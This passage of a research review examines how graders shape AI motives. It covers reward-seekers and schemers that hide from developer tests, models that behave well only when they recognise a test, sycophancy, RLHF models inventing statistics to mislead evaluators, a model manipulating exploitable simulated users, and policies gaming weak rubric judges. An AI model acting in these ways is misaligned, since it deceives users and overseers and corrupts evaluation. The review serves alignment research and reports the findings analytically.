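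After training, developers test a model, retrain it if they dislike what they see, and test it again before release, so their impressions act as another grader. Once the causal graph includes this step, strict reward-seekers no longer earn the maximum, because honest tests can reveal them. Repeatedly removing visible reward-seekers could select for good motives, or for influence-seekers and schemers that hide better. It could also teach a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. Mallen and Shlegeris think something like this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

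### Exploration, pretraining and reflection

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to reach the maximum. They compare their method to Bayesian inference, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on both its starting probability and the evidence. Here the evidence is how well a motive earns reward, and the starting probability depends on pretraining and on what is easy for a network to learn. These influences don't all favor the same family. For example, a single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow habits, but narrow habits are quicker to apply because they skip the reasoning about reward.

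Limited exploration keeps many models closer to where they started, since training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries. If a grader catches and penalizes a crude exploit a few times early in training, the model may stop trying anything similar and never discover the subtle version that would have worked. Several such accidents could make the final motives depend on the order of training in a way that no single causal graph captures. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible, and concede that their method would then be of little help.

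Oliver Habryka objected in a comment on their post that the method leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. *Fitness-Seekers* raises the same concern. A model that thinks at length about its own aims may find that "reward" has no clear meaning in much of its work after release, especially if training has stopped. If the model also has a weak long-term goal, that goal could gradually take over, because a motive concerned only with the current task gives the model less reason to preserve it.

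## The view that the starting model matters more than the source of reward

Reward training starts with a model that has already learned from a large part of the web. Some researchers think reward mostly strengthens dispositions that came from this earlier training. If they are right, whether people, AI judges or programs graded a model is only weak evidence about its values.

### Turner's argument

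Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which are the ones that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, because no reward has ever strengthened a computation about the button, and pressing it would only train the robot to press it more.

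On this account, an agent comes to want reward mainly if it was already thinking about reward when it received it. For example, someone who eats pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding" may come to care more about reward, while someone who eats it while thinking about their friends will probably just go out with them more often.

Cotra and Carlsmith argued that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Turner replied that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun, for example, running right always accompanied the reward. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

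The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment, much as Cotra does, that a sophisticated model will get more reward by aiming at reward itself than by aiming at the task. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, answered that a model might come to want task completion early on, while it still coincides with reward. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the two diverge only in rare cases, such as when an AI could seize control of its own reward. Finnveden found it less plausible if they always differ slightly, as with human feedback, where a model can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about what the rater will like. If Finnveden is right, the source of reward matters, because Turner's argument is weaker for some graders than for others.

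Turner also defines a "reward optimizer" narrowly, as a system that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. A coding model that skips difficult tests out of habit, like the one described earlier, need not meet this definition. A 2023 note limits the essay's argument to methods that use the kind of update described earlier. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

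### What pretraining contributes

Turner admitted not analyzing reward training that starts from a pretrained language model. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch, which let them control each model's pretraining data. The data included collections of worked mathematics solutions, each collection with a recognizable format. They then trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

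The models quickly settled on the format of a single collection. One model started with 62% of its solutions in the style of the collection OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM, but switched to TinyGSM within one pass over the training problems. A second model, which had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, started with a similar split. It settled on OpenMathInstruct1 even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, and it ended up less accurate than the first model. The same grader therefore strengthened different habits in the two models, and their initial behavior was a poor predictor of which.

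The mix of training problems also matters. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning matched each type of problem with the reasoning pattern that suited it best. When most training problems were of one type, the matching pattern came to dominate the model's output, which could look like a general preference for that pattern.

### Characters and the Assistant

The persona account applies the same idea to character, which is closer to values than solution formats are. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a vast range of characters, including fictional AIs, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. The three Anthropic researchers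 credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of a model's behavior it explains.

Some of the evidence offered for this view is behavior that no plausible reward would have taught. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its "secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories of AI takeover. Another piece of evidence is a study of GPT-4o in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior made the model misbehave broadly. The training strengthened an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

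A 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, described by Marks and colleagues, supports this view more directly. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

Later training does add preferences, though. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained network typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. The preference therefore developed after pretraining, and it affected text outside the Assistant's own replies.

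### What a rewarded act implies about the model

Marks and colleagues predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this second case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

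A toy model makes the reasoning exact. Suppose a language model's responses come from a mixture of characters, and P(c) is the share that come from character c. If training reinforces response y to prompt x with advantage A, the push on the logarithm of c's weight in the mixture is proportional to

A · [P(c | x, y) − P(c)],

where P(c | x, y) is the probability that c produced the response. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(c) · P(y | x, c). A character gains weight if the response is more typical of it than of the mixture as a whole.

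In an invented example, a helpful character has a 99% probability in the starting model and a malicious one has 1%. The helpful character slips an unrequested security flaw into one program in a thousand, and the malicious character does so in half of its programs. If a program has such a flaw, there is about an 83% chance that the malicious character wrote it, so reinforcing the program strongly favors that character. But if the user asked for the flaw and both characters would comply, the chance that the malicious character wrote it stays at 1%, and reinforcing the program favors neither.

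The grader affects this formula only through A. If a human rater, an AI judge and a test suite all reward the same response to the same prompt, they shift the mixture in the same direction. The model can also learn different things from a single grader if the same response appears in two different contexts. Graders still matter because they determine which responses earn a positive A, but the reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns from those responses.

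This changes what we should expect from behavior a grader doesn't check. Suppose a program penalizes a chatbot only for revealing its confidential instructions. The replies "I don't know" and "I can't say" earn the same reward, so under the formula for the ideal policy, their relative probability stays the same as in the starting model. But the first reply is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Some developers apply the same reasoning when they tell a model during training that hacking is permitted.

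The insecure-code results come from imitation training, in which the model learns from supplied examples. In reward training, the model has to produce the response itself, so it must already give some weight to a character that would respond that way. The two kinds of training work the same way in the toy model, but they may not in real networks.

A commenter on the version of *The persona selection model* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly would also have fit the account. In the toy example, if careless programmers make up half the mixture and leave such a flaw in 5% of their programs, the malicious character's probability rises only to about 16%.

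Marks replied that the training examples look egregious rather than careless, and that the account only has to predict an increase in malice from wherever the model started. Marks also gave a clearer example: a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away. Asking for predictions in advance still seems fair, since it is easy to think of a suitable character once the result is known.

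### Whether heavy training overrides the starting model

Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from models given fairly light training. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the account fails under strong reinforcement learning, because a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read. If training only chose among humanlike characters, the reasoning should stay humanlike.

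Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, described a more gradual process in a comment on the LessWrong post. In the scenario, an assistant starts out honest, but long training on difficult tasks distorts its idea of honesty until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. Its character drifts until it resembles nobody in the pretraining text, rather than switching to a different character.

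*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that pretraining text contains no real examples of superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate, perhaps badly. One commenter replied that traits strengthened earlier would mostly persist, since nothing makes a model choose a new character as it becomes more capable. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier training could make models less like any persona. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behavior no worse in 2025 than before, even though such training grew substantially that year, but they don't report a measurement.

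Exploration limits how far reward can move a model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a specific movie quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned to. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning, where trained models outperform their base models when given a few attempts per problem, but the base models often catch up when allowed many.

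But this limit depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues found that models could learn behavior they had almost never produced if the reward gave accurate partial credit for getting closer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also cites evidence that prolonged training can uncover behavior that extensive sampling from the base model does not. A pass-or-fail verifier may therefore leave a model closer to its starting point than a reward model or rubric that scores partial success. If so, the source of reward partly determines how much the starting model matters.

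### Reward-seeking as something learned from text

Unlike Turner's robot, which had no concept of reward when its training began, a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning and about AIs that will do anything for a high score. If one of the model's characters is an AI that games its training, that character will be strengthened whenever gaming is rewarded. Turner has since dropped the argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late to become a main goal. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously from ordinary reward training.

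A reward-seeking model could fit both this view and the view that every grader teaches the model to track the grader, but the two views differ on the cause. If reward-seeking comes from the training text, changing the parts about AI should make it less common even if the graders stay the same.

Grader-tracking might not require a persona that wants reward. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to maximize engagement could develop a simple "router" that switches to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if no persona aims to maximize engagement. Similarly, a router that responded to signs of the current grader could select a persona that flatters when a human is rating and one that special-cases the tests when a test suite is grading code.

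### What the view predicts

If the starting model matters most, models trained from the same base with different graders should resemble each other more than models trained from different bases with the same grader. When to expect this follows from the formula for the ideal trained policy, in which training adds β times the reward gap to the log-odds between two responses.

When two models start from the same base but are trained with different graders, their log-odds of giving one response over another differ by β times the difference between the graders' reward gaps for those responses. If the models instead share a grader but start from different bases, their log-odds differ by as much as they did before training, whatever the value of β. Suppose one base is four times as likely to give an honest response as a dishonest one, and another is four times as likely to give the dishonest one.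 Their log-odds differ by log 16, or about 2.8. If two graders' reward gaps differ by 0.1, changing the grader shifts the log-odds by only 0.5 at β = 5, but by more than changing the base does once β passes about 28.

Under heavy training, the prediction should therefore fail for behavior that the graders score differently. It is more likely to hold for behavior that they score alike or don't check, and on prompts unlike those in training, which the formula doesn't cover. Reasoning habits provide some support. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites a study in which base models differed, after reinforcement learning, in how much they checked their work and backtracked.

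Unlike a simple emphasis on pretraining, the persona account predicts that two copies of the same base model can diverge even when they are trained with the same grader to give the same responses. They should diverge if the prompts make those responses look like obedience in one copy's training and like cheating in the other's.

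## Human raters: do models learn to agree, or to seek approval?

The expectation that human ratings teach flattery combines two predictions. One is that training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more often, even when they are wrong. The other is that the model learns to pursue approval in general, through agreement, praise, a confident style or concealment, whichever works. The difference matters because better ratings on factual questions might correct a habit of agreeing, but a model that pursues approval would look for other ways to get it.

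The word "sycophancy" makes it easy to confuse agreeing with seeking approval. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note that the word traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a motive. Tests of language models usually count outputs, such as how often a model drops a correct answer. A high count supports the prediction that models learn to agree, but it doesn't show whether they seek approval.

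### What raters and reward models favored in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

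Developers had trained all five models partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and used those descriptions to fit a model predicting which response the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

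The researchers then studied the reward model used to train Claude 2. It had learned about helpfulness from human comparisons and about harmlessness from AI ones. They used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure, without any training. As N rose to 32, the selected responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the mistakes about poets became more common, as did feedback slanted toward the user's tastes.

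Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It preferred the persuasive response much less often when the correction also explained the error, but still did so 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Human crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each persuasive response from 4,096 attempts using another reward model, so these figures probably overstate how often an ordinary sycophantic answer would be preferred to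 a correction.

### When biased ratings tilt the reward

Whether agreement grows depends on the ratings, which helps explain these mixed results. By the covariance identity, weak optimization pressure increases agreement if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues work out which property of the raters' choices produces that difference.

Only comparisons between an agreeing response y₁ and a correcting response y₀ can create it. Comparing two agreeing responses shows which of them is better, but doesn't show whether agreement beats correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks y₁ over y₀ equal the difference in their rewards. Averaging over these mixed pairs, with both responses drawn from the base policy, gives the *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

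B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))] = E[r(x, y₁)] − E[r(x, y₀)].

If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward favors agreement when B is positive and correction when B is negative.

Raters can choose agreement more often than correction and still produce a reward that favors correction, if they react strongly enough to the worst cases. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for the ordinary responses and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B is about −0.09 and weak training reduces agreement.

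Real reward models don't fit exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error on mixed pairs and all the choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a B above about 0.22 guarantees that the reward favors agreement. A B of 0.22 corresponds to agreement winning about 55.5% of evenly matched comparisons.

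The researchers tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice by adding pressure from the user to factual questions, either a wrong suggestion or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, so the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

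They also tested whether this tilt predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They measured the tilt on another model's responses, divided the prompts by its direction, and applied best-of-N sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some forms of sycophancy rise while others fell. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across all prompts combined than the instruction-tuned version.

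The test gives stronger evidence for the link from reward to behavior than for the link from raters to reward. Shapira and colleagues did not estimate B from human choices, and the scored responses came from a model instructed to agree or correct.

They do offer a conjecture about when raters will be most biased. A rater may favor an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares that belief. The second reason should be strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, since any misconception in the prompt is then the rater's own. They therefore predict that ratings from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people.

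Existing results fit the conjecture but don't test it. In the Anthropic comparisons where belief-matching predicted raters' choices, people were rating their own conversations with a model. The crowdworkers who mostly preferred corrections with explanations were judging responses to someone else's misconception. But the two groups saw different responses to different prompts. A proper test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of responses.

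### Agreement that did not come from raters

Human ratings can't fully explain why models agree too readily if models already do so before anyone rates them. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to two behaviors that researchers had grouped under one name. The team used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of five open model families, from pretrained networks to released assistants.

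In single prompts, they measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" moves the model:

lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the claim's push toward it is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A low switching rate can therefore mean either that the claim had little influence or that the model was very sure of its original answer.

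Every pretrained model shifted toward the suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of suggestions across model families and datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion in the pair had the stronger effect before and after later training. Much of this deference may be repetition of whichever option was mentioned, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Later training made the models' lead for their original answer two to twenty times larger, so the released assistants switched answers less often even though the suggestions moved them at least as much.

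Giving in during a conversation, by contrast, appeared mainly after pretraining. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained networks largely kept their correct answers, especially those they held most firmly. Released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative, several assistants switched almost as often on firmly held answers as on loosely held ones.

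Giving in appears only after pretraining, which partly supports the rater explanation, but it was already present after instruction tuning, before any reward training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The experiments used multiple-choice answers given without reasoning first, mostly from models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger reasoning models.

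Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that models can become more likely to give in to users during preference training, even without human raters. The rate rose from 12% to 32% at this stage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In about half the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged the responses in most of the other pairs.

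The large Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained only on pairs of their responses gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels brought this down to 0.6%. Across 15 retrained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the student gave in. Yet the OLMo 3 data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the preferred response gave in wrongly. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect examples had little effect.

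A lesson such as "people like to be agreed with" therefore explains this increase poorly, because the data contained no such people. The student seems to have picked up a trait that distinguished one teacher from the other. Human ratings could still have caused the increase indirectly, if they made the large Qwen model sycophantic. OLMo 3's rate stayed about the same after later training on verifiable rewards.

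### More convincing without being more correct

A model can win a rater's approval in ways other than agreeing with them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

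Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from ratings of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general chat preferences. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

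If an invented statistic happens to raise the score, training strengthens the habit of inventing statistics, whether or not the model has any idea of a judge. The invented statistics are therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out how to deceive its judges. The programming result is even weaker evidence that models seek approval, because no person supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitates how people tend to check code. This weak programmatic check was enough to teach a model to write programs that fooled people. In a comparison run that rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the model's errors misled people far less.

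Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiment also has serious flaws. The reward models were never given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy was given a version cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

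They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges, and they reran only the version with the general reward model. They also found that the programming setup cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

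Given this criticism, the study provides little evidence of how much ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead. Its results fit the narrower claim that training makes a model more persuasive when neither the model nor the grader can tell which answer is true. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too.

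### Training on the approval of users

A user who clicks "thumbs up" has often already told the model a good deal about themselves, whereas a paid rater usually judges a stranger's conversation and is unknown to the model. To study what a model could learn from ratings by users who reveal such information, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The experiment therefore shows what such ratings would teach a model if real people gave them.

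Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one version of the counseling task, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

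Such targeting suggests that the model infers what each person wants to hear, but it would earn the same reward with a narrower rule of encouraging the user whenever a description contains certain cues. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often hardly changed after training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were exploitable. A general drive for approval would probably have raised those scores, unless the model inferred that it had nothing to gain in the test conversations. But harmful behavior learned in one task often carried over to related tasks, which a very narrow rule wouldn't explain.

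Williams and colleagues had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking at all. Training can produce this switch without the model planning it, even though it resembles a search for new ways to please. Discouraging replies continued to earn reward after the filter stopped the lies from earning it.

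Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered, although it had not done so in training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. It often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without claiming any benefit to the user. The researchers call this motivated reasoning but do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer. They also note that in an earlier experiment, a curriculum designed to lead models from flattery to tampering with the reward itself did so only in very rare cases.

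A similar pattern appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

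An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the existing rewards score an honest reply 0.3 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the existing rewards have a weight of 1, the total favors flattery once the ratings have a weight above 0.6, even if users' preference for flattery is no stronger than before.

Users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, but it launched the update anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

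The incident is good evidence that user ratings can make a deployed model more sycophantic, though it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish results for each change separately. The breadth of the behavior might reflect a general pursuit of approval, or training might have strengthened flattery, validation and encouragement directly, since users plausibly gave good ratings to each. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture covers this sort of case, because the people who wrote the prompts also supplied the ratings.

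### One motive or several habits

If a single motive produced both flattery and agreement, changing it inside the network should change both behaviors. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for a way to change each one separately. For each behavior, they took the network's average internal activity on responses that showed it and subtracted the average on responses that didn't. Adding a multiple of this difference to the network's activity while the model runs makes the behavior more or less common.

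In Qwen3-30B, adjusting sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across the network's layers. The other behavior most affected, either praise or agreement with correct claims, changed by only 1.0 point. Praise could also be adjusted separately. The behaviors were harder to separate in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where adjusting praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of another behavior by 7.9.

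The early layers represented agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones almost identically, but later layers clearly distinguished them. So when the model endorses a user's error, the network usually contains some information that the claim is false. A pure habit of repeating the prompt wouldn't require that information, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it to decide when to please the user.

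Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a similar separation among three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the network's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. The modes were strongest on different inputs, so the internal differences may partly reflect differences between the situations.

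These results are evidence against a single mechanism for all sycophancy. They are weaker evidence against a single motive, because a person who wants approval also uses different skills to flatter and to agree. Changing one skill would not change the other, even if both served the same aim. Vennemeyer and colleagues also inserted the praise they studied into the responses, so they could not observe what leads a model to offer praise.

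Measurements of spontaneous praise are now available for more recent models. In a later study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count praise as sycophantic only if it exceeds what the user deserves:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise − warranted praise).

The better a user's contribution is relative to what could be expected of them, the more praise it warrants. A child who solves 5 + 5 may deserve congratulations that would be absurd for a mathematics professor. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The exact rates depend on a contestable standard. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers, and with each other, about which praise was excessive.

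The differences between subjects are too large for that disagreement to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The economics and chemistry questions have answers that a grader can check, so training on correctness could have favored plain replies there, while raters of moral arguments had little besides tone to judge. A model would show this pattern if it had learned separate habits for separate subjects, or if it pursued approval and expected people with chemistry questions to want only the answer.

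## AI judges: do models learn to exploit the judge's errors?

A policy trained with an AI judge is predicted to learn to get credit under the written criteria without deserving it. This is different from adopting the judge's own leanings, which could happen even if the judge made no mistakes. Several experiments from 2026 compared the judge that supplied the reward with stronger judges that didn't, and found that policies exploited the judge's errors in ordinary training. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether those policies have an internal representation of a judge at all.

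### How a rubric becomes a reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats rubrics and constitutions as the same kind of object at different levels of generality.

For each criterion k in a rubric, the judge makes a yes-or-no decision g_k, which is 1 if it thinks the criterion holds for the response and 0 if not. Each criterion also has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions into one score:

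R = [Σ w_k g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights] / Σ |w_k|.

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating a correct dose of medicine, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A response that states the dose, avoids aspirin and doesn't mention doctors scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

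Now suppose the response adds "keep an eye on it", and the judge mistakes this for an explanation of when to see a doctor. The score rises by 0.3 to 1.0, the same as for a complete answer. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy, with β = 5, that increase multiplies the odds of the version with the empty phrase over the version without it by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

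Mahmoud and colleagues tested how often this happens by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses saved during training, but its grades did not affect the reward. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

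Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. A policy gains much more from errors that mostly give undeserved credit than from errors that fall equally in both directions.

The researchers then asked how much of what the policy was newly getting credit for was undeserved. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but rejected it at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is

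(total weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (total weight of newly credited criteria).

A rate of zero means that each new credit is accepted by at least one panel judge. The measure probably understates exploitation, because one judge's acceptance clears a credit even if the rest of the panel rejects it.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medicine, the rate under the weak judge rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion, so the problem was not limited to the small policy.

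The rate can rise without the policy exploiting the judge any faster, because once genuine improvement runs out, undeserved credits make up more of the new ones even if their number stays the same. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, and the policy trained with that judge also got worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. The researchers trained each combination only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

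Across the four main runs, they collected 53,447 undeserved credits and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them, such as one that named a drug's dose but not its side effects.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out, as with "keep an eye on it" in the fever example.
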